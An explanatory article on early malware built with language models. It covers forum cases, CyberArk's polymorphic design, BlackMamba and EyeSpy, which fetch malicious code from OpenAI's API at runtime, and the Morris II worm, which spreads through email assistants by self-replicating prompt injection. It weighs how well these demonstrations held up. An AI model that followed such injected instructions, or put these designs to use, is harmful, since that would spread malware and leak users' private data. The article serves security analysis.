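# Early demonstrations of malware built on language models: BlackMamba, Morris II and the warnings of 2022 to 2024

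## What did the first attempts to write malware with ChatGPT show?

Malware is software designed to spy on other people's computers, damage them or hold them to ransom. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that produces text, including program code, in response to a request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, on 30 November 2022. Security researchers had used it to write malware before Christmas, and over the next two years companies and universities built proofs of concept, which are prototypes meant to show that something can be done, not to harm anyone. The best known are BlackMamba, a program that got its harmful code from OpenAI's model each time it ran, and Morris II, a piece of text that made AI email assistants pass on copies of it.

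"AI malware" can mean two things. AI-assisted malware is written with a model's help but doesn't need the model to run, so to a defender it is a file like any other. LLM-enabled malware calls a model while it runs to get code, commands or decisions, so the defender faces code that didn't exist until the program was on the machine. This kind of malware has to reach a model, usually through an account that the model's owner can close. We can learn little about one kind from evidence about the other; for example, a criminal getting help with a script doesn't show that malware can rewrite itself on a victim's laptop.

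A keylogger is malware that records what a person types. Antivirus software once relied mostly on signatures, which are distinctive pieces of code from known malware. Polymorphic malware changes its code from copy to copy but not its behaviour, so a signature for one copy misses the next. (Some authors reserve "metamorphic" for code that rewrites its own structure.) Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors what programs do on a computer as well as what their files contain, so new code alone shouldn't evade it. A command-and-control server is a machine the attacker uses to send malware instructions or code and to receive stolen data. A prompt is the text given to a model, including instructions and any material to work on. An API lets a program, rather than a person at a chat window, send prompts to a model.

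### Check Point and the forums

In December 2022, the academic paper *Chatbots in a Botnet World* (2022) put questions about malware behaviour to ChatGPT, while Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022), researchers at the security company Check Point, built a whole attack in *OpwnAI*. Their rule was to write no code themselves and only fit the pieces together. ChatGPT wrote a phishing email in the name of a hosting company and a macro (a small program inside an Office document) for the accompanying Excel file. Codex, an OpenAI model that turns English into code, wrote the reverse shell that the macro would download, a program that connects back to the attacker and carries out commands. The first macro was naive, and the researchers improved it through further exchanges with ChatGPT but stopped while it was still basic.

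All of that is AI-assisted. The researchers also built a small LLM-enabled backdoor, almost three months before BlackMamba. It takes an instruction in plain English, sends it to Codex through the API and runs whatever Python code Codex returns. Ben-Moshe and colleagues reported no tests against security products, and conceded that simple procedures would stop what they had shown.

Were criminals doing the same? Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, gives three cases from underground forums:

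- On 29 December a forum member posted a Python program that looks for 12 common file types, copies and compresses them, and uploads them to a server. It worked. It also sent the stolen files unencrypted, so that anyone along the way could read them.
- On 21 December a member called USDoD posted an encryption script, the first script he had ever made. When another user remarked that it looked like OpenAI's code, he confirmed that it had given him a hand. It was a jumble of encryption and decryption functions, and someone would have had to fix its errors before it could serve as ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment.
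- On New Year's Eve a third member explained how to build a dark-web marketplace with ChatGPT. The code he published looked up cryptocurrency prices.

USDoD is the most interesting case because he was already an established criminal, selling stolen databases and access to companies, and lacked only programming skills. Check Point judged that he was not a developer. The first poster was technically able and seemed to be teaching others. Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) was based on the same three threads. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start".

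Three weeks later, *I, Chatbot* (2023), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counted about 1,582 references on dark-web and closed forums to people discussing or sharing malicious code from ChatGPT. The company's analysts had found "buggy but functional malware" within days of the chatbot's launch, including a plausible program for swapping cryptocurrency addresses on a victim's clipboard. But the count overstates how much malware people were making. The analysts judged most of the threads to be speculation with no code. Much of the code they did see resembled what was already public, and they expected most antivirus products to catch it. Some sellers were passing off trivial scripts as "ChatGPT malware" to cheat beginners. The two posters behind Check Point's malware cases were using the press coverage to raise their standing on the forum.

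### CyberArk's design

The most widely repeated claim came from the security company CyberArk, which in January 2023 described malware that would run on the victim's machine and fetch its harmful code from OpenAI's model. The program itself would contain only a Python interpreter, a link to the attacker's command-and-control server, and a routine for checking and running new code.

To encrypt files, the attacker's server sends an order to the program, which requests an encryption function from the model and receives it as text. The code may not work, so the program first tries it on a test file with known contents and sends the result to the server. The program keeps requesting new functions until the server can decrypt the result and tells it to go ahead. The interpreter then runs the code, which the program can delete afterwards. Nothing plainly malicious is on the disk for antivirus software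 to find, and the next request may produce a different version of the same function.

The researchers also reported that the chat window refused some of their requests while the API seemed to have no content filter, and they didn't know why. The difference came at least partly from the models. The researchers' code fragments call text-davinci-003, a related OpenAI model, rather than the one behind the chat window. Four months later, in *An Attacker's Dream?*, Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues (2023) got malware code from text-davinci-003 every time without any tricks, while the newer gpt-3.5-turbo rejected the same prompts on the same OpenAI page.

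CyberArk published a design and fragments of code. To show how the malware could mutate, the researchers had the model write two versions of one code-injection routine, each using different Windows functions, with a harmless placeholder for the payload. They left out the details of how the program and server would communicate, and they did not report testing the assembled malware against any security product. They still wrote that it could "easily evade security products", a line Gizmodo repeated to a general audience. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) cites the design as a practical implementation in which CyberArk's researchers successfully produced polymorphic malware.

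### Hutchins's reply

Marcus Hutchins, who had written banking malware before he became famous for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, tried to get ChatGPT to write malware. "It took me three hours to get a functional piece of code," he said in CyberScoop's *Reality check*, and that was in Python, an easy language. He got a file-encryption routine, but when he tried to combine it with other parts, the model made beginner's errors in the order of steps and the combined program generally failed.

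Hutchins gave his reasons in February 2023 in *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*, published under the name MalwareTech. The code was weak. When he asked for a program to steal cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) from the Chrome browser, the code looked in the wrong folder, didn't account for Chrome's encryption and read a database as if it were a plain file. Hutchins recognized these errors because he knew the subject, but a novice would not have known why the program failed. The model could also take in too little text at once to work on anything larger than a snippet. And the same prompt produced different code each time, which made it very hard to debug several pieces and fit them together.

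The first two limits have gone. Current models write long working programs and take in whole projects at a time, and *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists research frameworks that generate complete attack chains. The security company Netskope did later find malware code from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 "too unreliable and ineffective for operational deployment", according to ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow*, but those models are of the 2023 generation. Models still give varying answers to the same prompt, though this matters less now that coding tools run and correct their own output. The same variation that frustrated Hutchins was useful to CyberArk, which wanted polymorphic code.

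His objections to CyberArk's design have held up better, because most of them don't depend on how well the model codes. He argued that polymorphism defeats signatures, but security products had long since added behavioural detection, emulation (running a suspect program in simulation) and sandboxing (running it in isolation). Python malware also has to be packaged in a wrapper to run on an ordinary Windows machine, so changing the Python inside gains little. The scheme had many points of failure, he said, and would stop working if OpenAI noticed and blocked it. Criminals could already buy better disguises from "crypting services", which repackage malware to get it past antivirus software. His final objection, that malware relying on an outside service to rewrite it isn't polymorphic, is about terminology. The dependence on OpenAI is a serious weakness, although attackers can avoid it by running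 a model on their own hardware.

Hutchins was less convincing when he argued that better models would come with better filtering, which would stop beginners from using them for malware. Almost everything malware does, legitimate software does too, as Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University points out in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*. A filter that checks one innocent-looking function at a time therefore has little basis for blocking any of them.

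### The tests of 2023

Three sets of experiments that year put numbers on the argument, all with models that are now several generations old.

Marcus Botacin of Texas A&M University sent GPT-3 more than 20,000 automated queries for the paper *GPThreats-3*. When asked for a complete piece of malware, the model produced only prose about malware or an isolated fragment of code. Botacin therefore split the job into ten common behaviours, such as deleting a file or starting automatically with Windows, and requested each one 100 times. The share of working answers ranged from 90% for deleting a file to 10% for the hardest behaviour. Each behaviour took two to five attempts to work. A script then fixed the model's recurring errors and inserted the pieces into a skeleton that Botacin had written in advance. The first complete sample was ready after 67 seconds, although a person who understood malware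 had already designed it.

Botacin then combined alternative versions of each behaviour into 10,000 programs, of which 4,820 worked. This is the best early evidence that a model can produce variants in bulk. Botacin uploaded them over 14 days to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines. Between 4 and 55 engines flagged each variant, and later variants were detected more often because antivirus companies had updated their products. An attacker with thousands of variants therefore has days before detection improves, and which variants evade it is partly luck.

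In May 2023, Pa Pa and colleagues in Yokohama and Delft took the viewpoint of someone with moderate skill and made seven kinds of malware and two attack tools with ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 and Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT is a program that splits a goal into steps and writes its own prompts. The programs ran to about 400 lines, and each took at most 90 minutes to write and debug. In three of the nine cases, ChatGPT did not produce code until the researchers added "jailbreak" prompts, which were already circulating online and get a model to ignore its restrictions.

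Their Auto-GPT result supports Hutchins's complaint that experts were "not realizing how much they're contributing". Auto-GPT produced usable code in none of the nine cases when given only a general goal, such as writing ransomware, but it produced code in all nine when the researchers listed the functions they wanted. In mid-2023, users still had to specify in detail what the code should do. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point had made a similar point to CyberScoop, saying that the attacker has to know exactly what he wants.

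On average, 13% of VirusTotal's engines flagged the programs. Five antivirus products running in the laboratory caught between 22% and 29% of them, depending on which model had written the code, and one leading EDR product caught none. When the researchers had the models disguise the code, detection usually rose, because the models used simple tricks that antivirus companies knew well. Only the EDR result seems to contradict Hutchins, and it concerns a single unnamed product and programs that ran alone on a test machine, without the other activity of a break-in that might have aroused suspicion. The researchers also did not test equivalent programs written by hand. New malware often gets past scanners for a while whoever writes it, so the figures don't show that these products missed the programs because AI wrote them.

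In November 2023 Trend Micro, another security company, gave GPT-3.5 a narrower task. For *A Closer Look at ChatGPT's Role in Automated Malware Creation*, its researchers requested snippets in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, for techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. About 42% of the snippets did what the researchers wanted, 10% did part of it and 48% failed. All of them needed editing, if only to put in the right file path. The success rate ranged from 77% for techniques that gather information about a system to 20% for techniques that evade defences. Trend Micro concluded that full automation was not yet possible and that the model mainly helped people who already understood the whole process.

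### What criminals were doing by the end of 2024

Criminals were mostly unimpressed. The security company Sophos read four prominent criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, also from November 2023. Two had fewer than 100 posts on AI, compared with almost 1,000 on cryptocurrency over a similar period. Users traded jailbreaks and stolen ChatGPT accounts, and accused the sellers of "criminal" chatbots of fraud. WormGPT, the most famous of those chatbots, had closed in August, and its developer admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Sophos found only a few examples of AI-written malware, nearly all in Python and none of it sophisticated. People who use AI successfully in attacks have little reason to announce it, so a forum study will undercount them. When Sophos returned to the forums a year later for *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train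 (yet)*, it found only a small shift.

Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki in Japan, used generative AI to make a ransomware-like program at home around 31 March 2023. According to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*, he got past the safeguards by rephrasing his prompts and had his code in under six hours. Tokyo police arrested him in May 2024, apparently the country's first such case, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). That October the Tokyo District Court gave him a suspended three-year sentence, as Dissent (2024) reported in *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*. He was convicted of creating the program, so the conviction does not show how well it would have worked on a victim.

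Evidence of AI-written code in live campaigns was still limited in September 2024, when HP (2024) reported scripts that were infecting French-speaking users. Its researchers inferred from the style that a model had helped write them: every line had a comment explaining it, the structure was tidy, and the function names were in the author's native language. Attackers normally hide what their code does, so the comments are a real clue, but only a stylistic one. HP Wolf Security (2024), the company's security division, judged a model's involvement "highly likely". Patrick Schläpfer, one of the researchers, said that speculation about attackers using AI was rife but evidence was scarce. The scripts installed AsyncRAT, a spying tool that anyone could already get for free, so if HP is right, the model helped to deliver existing malware.

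## How did BlackMamba work, and did it show that detection fails?

BlackMamba was LLM-enabled, meaning that it called a language model while it ran. The scripts HP found were AI-assisted at most, as was nearly everything else criminals had made with ChatGPT by then. HYAS (2023), a security company in Vancouver, released BlackMamba on 7 March 2023 with a blog post and a white paper by its engineer Jeff Sims. Sims had set out to simplify CyberArk's design from two months earlier by removing the attacker's server.

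### The design

The program on the victim's machine is a harmless-looking Python script that an open-source tool has turned into a stand-alone application. It contains no keylogging code, only a written request for some, which it sends to OpenAI's API when it starts. The API returns Python code as text, and the program passes it to exec(), a standard Python function that runs text as code inside the running program. The keylogger therefore exists only in memory, never as a file on the disk. The program posts the recorded keystrokes, which may include passwords and card numbers, to a Microsoft Teams channel that the attacker controls. Many companies use Teams all day, and Teams encrypts its traffic, so a firewall is unlikely to block the stolen text. Sims (2025), in *The Apex Adversary*, later reduced the design to a prompt, a model and an "executor" that runs whatever the model returns.

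On the next run, the program sends the same request and gets different code for the same job. HYAS called this "truly polymorphic", which fairly describes the keylogger but not BlackMamba as a whole. The host program, the request stored inside it, the libraries the generated code may use, and the two outside services all stay the same. A defender who has captured one copy can write a signature for the host program or the request, and that signature will match every other copy however often the keylogger changes.

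Long before BlackMamba, malware authors evaded signatures by encrypting or repackaging their code, or by building an engine that rewrites it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) also describes server-side polymorphism, in which the malware contacts its command-and-control server and receives a freshly altered version of itself. BlackMamba works similarly, but uses OpenAI's model in place of the attacker's server. The paper also suggests that an attacker could turn an ordinary AI agent with harmless tools to malicious work by sending it a new prompt, without sending any code.

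The model did not always return working code. Sims acknowledged this, and his program used a crude check that sent the request again after a failure. Retrying helps when the code crashes, but code can also run without an error and record nothing. Because the design had no server, the attacker would learn of that only from an empty Teams channel.

### Zero alerts

HYAS tested BlackMamba "many" times against one EDR product, which it described as industry-leading but did not name. HYAS's *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity* reports that the malware "triggered zero alerts or detections". The company concluded that such malware was "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions", a line that appeared the next day in Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023). Two years later, an academic survey, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software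 Security* (2025), still presented the evasion as an established fact.

HYAS didn't report how many times it ran the test or what settings the product used. The most important omission is that it didn't also run an ordinary keylogger in the same wrapper. If the product didn't react to that way of recording keys, or trusted programs that the user had started by hand, it would also have missed an unchanging keylogger written by a person, and the result would have had nothing to do with OpenAI's model.

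Repeating the test adds very little, because polymorphism helps only once defenders have studied an earlier copy. If the EDR company had never seen BlackMamba, it had no signature for the changing code to evade on any run. Any newly written keylogger would have had the same advantage in the test. To find out whether the changes mattered, HYAS would have had to let a product learn to detect one version and then compare its responses to that version and a new one. Botacin's uploads to VirusTotal, where detection of new variants improved over time, came closer to such a test.

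Two weeks after the release, Matt Holland, who worked for a Canadian intelligence agency before he co-founded the security company Field Effect, raised more questions in the company's *The Brass Tacks of AI and Cybersecurity*. He asked whether the EDR was a trial version, which may lack functions, and whether it had the latest rules. He also asked whether a debugger was running, which makes some products switch off parts of themselves, and whether anyone had checked the central server, where analysts can see events that never raise an alert on the machine itself. He wanted to know how the product had handled the original, hand-written keylogger. His gut feeling was that the product didn't recognise the keylogging technique or that HYAS hadn't fully set up the product.

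Holland also pointed out that the test began with the program already running on the machine. A real attacker first has to get it there, and an unsigned, previously unseen program contacting OpenAI from an office computer gives an EDR product signs it can use to detect the attack. He said that even basic products would catch several of BlackMamba's actions in real use. He may well be right, but he reported no test of this, and Field Effect sells a competitor to the products he was discussing.

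In work he presented in 2025, Sims ran a well-known attack sequence against Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint with and without an added evasive step. BlackMamba had lacked this kind of comparison.

### Was there really no command and control?

HYAS also promoted BlackMamba as working without command-and-control infrastructure. In its announcement, HYAS made the careful claim that no such infrastructure was needed "to deliver or verify the malicious keylogger functionality", but Dark Reading quoted a looser version, that BlackMamba eliminated command-and-control communication.

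In BlackMamba, OpenAI's API supplies the code and Microsoft Teams collects the keystrokes. Together they do both jobs of a command-and-control server, on machines that belong to other companies. This helps the attacker because defenders can block the address of a criminal's server as soon as they find it, but few companies could block Teams.

The drawback is one that Hutchins had found in CyberArk's design. OpenAI can cut the malware off, and in this case Microsoft can too. Matthew Kosinski noted in an article for IBM that by early 2024 the two companies had caught and stopped several state-backed groups that were using their models as coding assistants. A provider can also replace a model with one that refuses more requests.

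The attacker also gives up the ability to change BlackMamba's orders after infection. An ordinary command-and-control server can send new ones, but BlackMamba has only the one request stored inside it. To direct it after infection, an attacker would have to add back the kind of channel that Sims removed.

### SentinelOne's reply

Within weeks, SentinelOne, which sells an EDR product, responded with *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware*, which argued that none of the three supposed novelties was new. Attackers had long hidden their traffic in trusted services such as Dropbox, Pastebin and Microsoft's cloud. Polymorphism was old, and was one of the reasons the industry had moved beyond signatures. Keeping malicious code in memory was also an old trick, and the company wrote that several EDR products, including its own, could observe what such code did.

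This history is accurate, and specialists elsewhere agreed. Kevin Henson, who reverse engineers malware at IBM, told Kosinski that defenders had seen these capabilities before. His colleague Ruben Boonen, who tests clients' security by attacking their systems with permission, did not think HYAS's programs would succeed in that work, though he was judging from the technical descriptions and had not tried them. But a combination of familiar techniques can still get past a given product, so familiarity alone doesn't refute HYAS's result.

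In a video of 16 March, SentinelOne (2023) had ChatGPT write a Python keylogger that also deleted Windows' shadow copies, the snapshots from which users can restore lost files. The presenters moved the code by hand into a script, turned it into an application and launched it. SentinelOne's product detected and stopped it.

This was SentinelOne's own imitation of BlackMamba. The crucial difference was that its code was already in the application when it started, and it neither called a model nor generated new code on each run. The company had tested AI-assisted malware and presented the result as an answer to LLM-enabled malware. It had also added a function that deletes shadow copies. Ransomware often does this so that victims can't recover their files, and security products watch for it closely, but a keylogger has no need to do it. The video doesn't make clear which function triggered the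 detection. HYAS had shown that a product it wouldn't name raised no alert, and SentinelOne had shown that a product it was selling did, but neither had tested whether changing the code affects detection.

### What is changing code worth?

Three years later, Marcus Hutchins returned to his case against AI polymorphism in an interview for Expel, the security company where he now works (Finch, 2026, *AI malware*). He says self-rewriting code is "kind of a solved issue" and that AI does not even make it easier. In his view, products that monitor which files a program opens and which processes it interferes with are hardly affected by whether the program rewrites itself a thousand or a billion times a second.

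Hutchins goes a little too far when he says that the industry "got rid of" antivirus software based on signatures. Holland agrees with him about polymorphism, comparing it to repainting an aeroplane that still has wings, but says EDR products still use signatures because they are quick and, when well made, very reliable. Watching behaviour takes more computing power and produces more false alarms, since legitimate programs sometimes use the same techniques as malware. An attacker who makes signatures useless has therefore taken away the less demanding method, even if watching behaviour still works.

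*The Infinite Mutation Engine* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) examined how much variety a current model can produce, and at what cost. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 200 working versions of a data-stealing program in Lua, a small scripting language. Each version had three modules, which found files, encrypted them and sent them to a server, and a script that joined the modules. Separate instances of the model wrote tests for the modules, an ordinary program tested the whole, and code that failed went back for repair. The prompts for 100 versions described only the task. The prompts for the other 100 also listed earlier versions and included an instruction to do something different.

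The researchers measured the distance between two programs by turning each into a tree of its grammatical parts and counting the edits needed to change one tree into the other, as a share of the larger tree's size. A distance of 0 means identical structure. Without an instruction to vary, the encryption modules were already 0.38 apart on average, although 89 of the 100 used the same broad family of cipher. With the instruction, the average rose only to 0.43, but every module had its own cipher design and no two were closer than 0.26. The average distance between joining scripts rose far more, from 0.085 to 0.38. At three of the four stages, a standard program for sorting samples into families could not place 88% to 93% of the deliberately varied samples.

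Hortea and colleagues put the cost of each working version at $0.41 with the plain prompts and $0.73 with the demand for novelty. Both figures assume a discount for prompt text that the model has already processed, and they exclude the calls used to write the tests. Without the discount, the second figure rises to $1.16. Even with these added costs, a criminal could afford a different version for every victim.

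Yet one signature, a short run of code, matched every version, because all the joining scripts loaded the modules by the same file names and the sending modules shared a function with a fixed name. On their own, the file-finding and encryption modules needed up to two or three signatures. The researchers call this polymorphism "wide but shallow".

That result is weak evidence because the fixed parts came from the experiment's own design. The researchers had divided the program into modules that had to find one another, and the model couldn't rename the connections without breaking the program. An attacker could request a single undivided program, which Hortea and colleagues expect to be harder to catch. They also examined only the text of the code, not its behaviour, and ran no commercial security product. The model wrote everything in advance, so the attacker in their scenario can discard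 whatever fails, while BlackMamba must run whatever code arrives on the victim's machine.

BlackMamba also has a fixed part, though, and it is harder to eliminate because a program on the machine has to call the model. An attacker could disguise this host program differently for each victim with the repackaging services that Hutchins described in 2023. But then repackaging, an older technique, would be what evades signatures, and the model would add little.

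The obvious way to escape the provider's control is to run a model on the victim's machine, but the model's size makes this difficult. Hortea and colleagues tested seven small models on only the file-finding module. The five smallest never produced working code, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), succeeded in 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. Its programs looked even more varied than Claude's, mostly because they contained different errors.

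Larger open models do much better after training for the task. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on real attack scripts and commands. They argue that an attacker could compress such a model to run on modest hardware. But even at four bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which is a lot to copy unnoticed onto an office laptop.

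Pianese and colleagues' experiment also provides the behavioural evidence missing from Hortea and colleagues' experiment. The researchers gave the models descriptions of real PowerShell malware, ran the resulting scripts and the originals in an isolated copy of Windows, and recorded which of a public set of detection rules each one triggered. The model-written scripts often looked quite different from the originals. But in the median case both scripts triggered 84.5% of the rules that either one triggered, and in 48.4% of cases they triggered exactly the same rules. This is close to what Hutchins and Holland would predict. Because Pianese and colleagues had switched off the machine's defences to let the malware run, they measured the traces it left, not whether a security product would have stopped it. Their descriptions also set out the original's actions step by step, which made similar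 behaviour more likely.

Attackers can also change malware's behaviour, by revising it until the detector stops raising alerts. Windows Central reported in July 2025 that a researcher had trained a model on Microsoft Defender's alerts until its malware got past the product about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reports that criminals have since used AI agents to refine malware against named EDR products, with an unprotected machine for comparison. The agents reported near-universal success, but the logs do not clearly support that. In both cases the attacker could test malware against a detector and keep what worked, whereas BlackMamba varied its code with no information about what the EDR product had detected.

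### EyeSpy

HYAS followed BlackMamba on 2 August 2023 with EyeSpy, which it announced as "fully autonomous malware". Sims told VPNOverview that the two had only the polymorphism in common. The white paper, *EyeSpy* (2023), describes a program that gets code from OpenAI's API to list what is running on the machine, then has the model match those programs with ways of spying on them. When the user opens the video-calling program Zoom, for example, EyeSpy requests code to record the microphone, compiles it in memory and runs it. If the code fails, EyeSpy sends it back to the API with the error message and repeats this until the code runs, a clear improvement on BlackMamba's retry check. EyeSpy was less autonomous than the announcement suggested. To keep the results predictable, HYAS had chosen three spying methods in advance (recording the screen, the clipboard or the microphone), and the model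 decided only which method suited each program. HYAS said that it had deliberately left EyeSpy short of a working weapon. *Introducing EyeSpy* gave the aim as malware that "could run fully undetected", and the white paper has a section on evasion, but the paper reports no test against any security product.

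## How did Morris II spread, and what did its experiments measure?

Morris II is a worm, which is malware that copies itself to new hosts. Its hosts are email assistants. One assistant writes a copy of the worm into an outgoing email, and the recipient's assistant reads it. Unlike BlackMamba and EyeSpy, Morris II is only text. It runs no code of its own on the victim's computer, and the attacker needs no OpenAI account, because the model that follows its instructions is the one the victim's email assistant already uses.

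Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi introduced Morris II in March 2024 in the paper *Here Comes The AI Worm*. Cohen was a student at the Technion in Haifa and at Cornell Tech in New York, where Nassi also worked, and Bitton was at the software company Intuit. They named it after the first internet worm, which Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released in 1988. In January 2025 they revised the paper with new experiments on different models and mailboxes, so the two versions give different numbers.

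### Indirect prompt injection and retrieval

A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and pointed out that it could produce worms, since an email assistant both reads and sends messages. They built a mock assistant with an address book and showed that a malicious email could make it send the same instructions to the user's contacts. In another demonstration, an assistant saved part of the attack in its long-term memory and was compromised again in a later session.

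Cohen and colleagues credit that paper with an "initial discussion" of such malware, which is a little ungenerous, since it had already shown a message spreading itself. But Greshake and colleagues gave only single examples, with emails prepared for the purpose. With Morris II, Cohen and colleagues added a route through the assistant's stored mail and measured how often each step worked.

That route depends on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored documents similar to a request and gives them to the model as context. An email assistant can't easily show the model a whole mailbox for every reply, so it turns each stored email into a list of numbers that reflects its content. It then does the same with the new message and fetches the emails whose numbers are closest.

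### From the attacker to the second victim

Suppose the attacker sends an infected email to Alice, whose assistant stores it with the rest of her mail. Later, Bob writes to Alice. To prepare a reply, her assistant retrieves the stored emails most closely related to Bob's, including the attacker's, and gives them to the model along with Bob's message. The model follows the hidden instructions by writing a normal reply, then adding a copy of the instructions and any phone numbers and addresses it finds in Alice's other emails. The reply goes to Bob, and his assistant stores it. The same thing can happen when someone next writes to Bob. In an account that Schneier on Security (2024) excerpted, Nassi explains that the reply carrying the stolen data "later infects new hosts".

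The researchers call this "zero-click" because neither Alice nor Bob has to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the assistant must store, fetch and process the email automatically. In the revised paper, the assistant only drafts emails, so the user does have to click to send them.

The text that does all this is an adversarial self-replicating prompt. It contains a jailbreak to make the model accept the attacker's instructions, an order to copy the prompt into the output, and an order to do something harmful. Innocent text can surround these parts. The March 2024 paper states the condition for replication as:

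G(w ∥ x ∥ y) → payload ∥ x

Here G is the model, x is the prompt, w and y are the text around it, and ∥ means "joined to". Given an input that contains x, the model must produce both the harmful content (the payload) and x itself, so that its output can make the next model do the same. The payload changes with each mailbox, but every output must repeat x. BlackMamba's fixed part was a program on the victim's machine, whereas the fixed part of Morris II is x, which travels in every infected email, where a filter can look for it.

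### The image that gets itself forwarded

The March 2024 version had a second route, which didn't hide the worm in stored mail. Some assistants use a model to decide whether to answer an email, forward it or treat it as spam, and then act on the result. Cohen and colleagues took a real advertisement from the drone maker DJI that LLaVA, an open model that reads images as well as text, had classified as spam. They altered the attached picture, by amounts too small to notice, until LLaVA classified the email as one to forward. The assistant would then forward it to people the model picked from the user's recent correspondence, and their assistants would do the same. This worm spreads as soon as it arrives, while the text worm spreads only when a later message leads the assistant to retrieve it.

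To calculate the changes, the attacker needs a copy of the model, or has to hope that a picture made for one model also works on another. The researchers found that hiding text in a picture became less reliable as the text got longer. They didn't measure how fast the image worm spread because they reasoned that a "forward" classification guaranteed that it would spread. The revised paper dropped the image worm and left non-text inputs to future work.

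### Fifty emails

The first version of the paper used 50 emails from one author's academic account, half received and half sent, to test the text worm. The researchers took each received email in turn, put the other 49 and the worm in the database, and had GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Pro write a reply. They repeated this with 5 to 50 emails of context.

More context made the assistant more likely to retrieve the worm but made the model less likely to follow the worm's prompt. With 5 to 15 emails as context, Gemini Pro copied the prompt and leaked data every time the assistant retrieved the worm, but this happened for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages. With 35 or more emails, retrieval rose to at least 65%, but Gemini Pro followed the prompt at most 30% of the time. The worm spread most often between these two ranges, once every two to five emails by the paper's estimate. These figures are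 rough because the test used only 25 incoming emails, so 5% to 10% is one or two emails.

### Two thousand emails

The January 2025 revision of *Here Comes The AI Worm* used a public collection of emails from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The researchers picked 20 employees and took 100 emails from each. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model, the assistant wrote 50 new emails per employee from a subject line, expanded 50 drafts and answered 50 received emails. That made 3,000 trials, which the researchers scored as follows:

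combined rate = retrieval rate × replication rate × payload rate

The retrieval rate is how often the assistant fetched the worm. The replication rate is how often the model copied the whole prompt word for word. This is a strict test, since an altered copy might also work. The payload rate is how often the output contained at least one item of private data. If the assistant fetched the worm 25% of the time, for example, and the other two rates were each 90%, the combined rate would be 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20%.

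When the assistant fetched 20 emails, the worm copied itself onward in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The rate was lower for new emails written from a subject line. The worm opened with a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron to make it resemble the employees' mail, but the subject lines didn't mention the company.

The 20% depends heavily on how small the mailboxes were. Each database held 100 emails including the worm, so an assistant that fetched 20 at random would have fetched the worm a fifth of the time. In a separate test, the assistant fetched 70% of the stored emails. The worm with the Enron paragraph was among them 77.1% of the time, slightly more than the 70% expected by chance, while a version that opened with friendly congratulations was among them only 19.5% of the time. If the assistant fetched 20 emails from a mailbox of 10,000, a worm that did no better than chance would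 turn up once in 500 retrievals.

A real attacker would therefore have to write about something the victim's correspondents often bring up, or send many infected emails. The Morris II paper says that naming an organisation makes it easier to target. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a paper on getting planted text retrieved, includes a prompt modelled on Morris II among its test attacks.

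### Twenty hops

The researchers also tested whether the worm could survive repeated copying. They arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm down each line, using the model's output at one hop as the infected email at the next. The share of outputs containing both the prompt and leaked data stayed above 90% until the 11th hop. By the 20th it had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the amount of context. With ten emails of context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64% by the last hop.

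In these runs the researchers placed the worm in the context at every hop, as if retrieval had always succeeded. The results therefore don't measure how likely a worm is to travel through 20 real mailboxes.

The worm copied its prompt more reliably than it collected accurate data. When the researchers had it collect only email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were wrong with ten emails in the context, and 37% with 100. Often the wrong address was one that Gemini 1.5 Flash had made up for an employee whose name appeared in an old thread.

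### What stood between the laboratory and a real outbreak

In both versions, Cohen and colleagues attacked assistants they had built themselves rather than existing products, to avoid releasing a worm. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Google before publication. Google classified the behaviour as intended, though its AI red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, later asked for a meeting. The researchers conceded that few networks of such assistants existed in early 2024, but predicted that worms would appear in real products within a few years.

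The most obvious obstacle to the worm is human review. An infected reply contains a block of odd instructions and a list of other people's details, so anyone who reads the draft before sending it is likely to notice. An attacker can make the instructions invisible with special characters, but according to the revised paper, the leaked data would still show. The worm is therefore most dangerous where an assistant sends replies without review.

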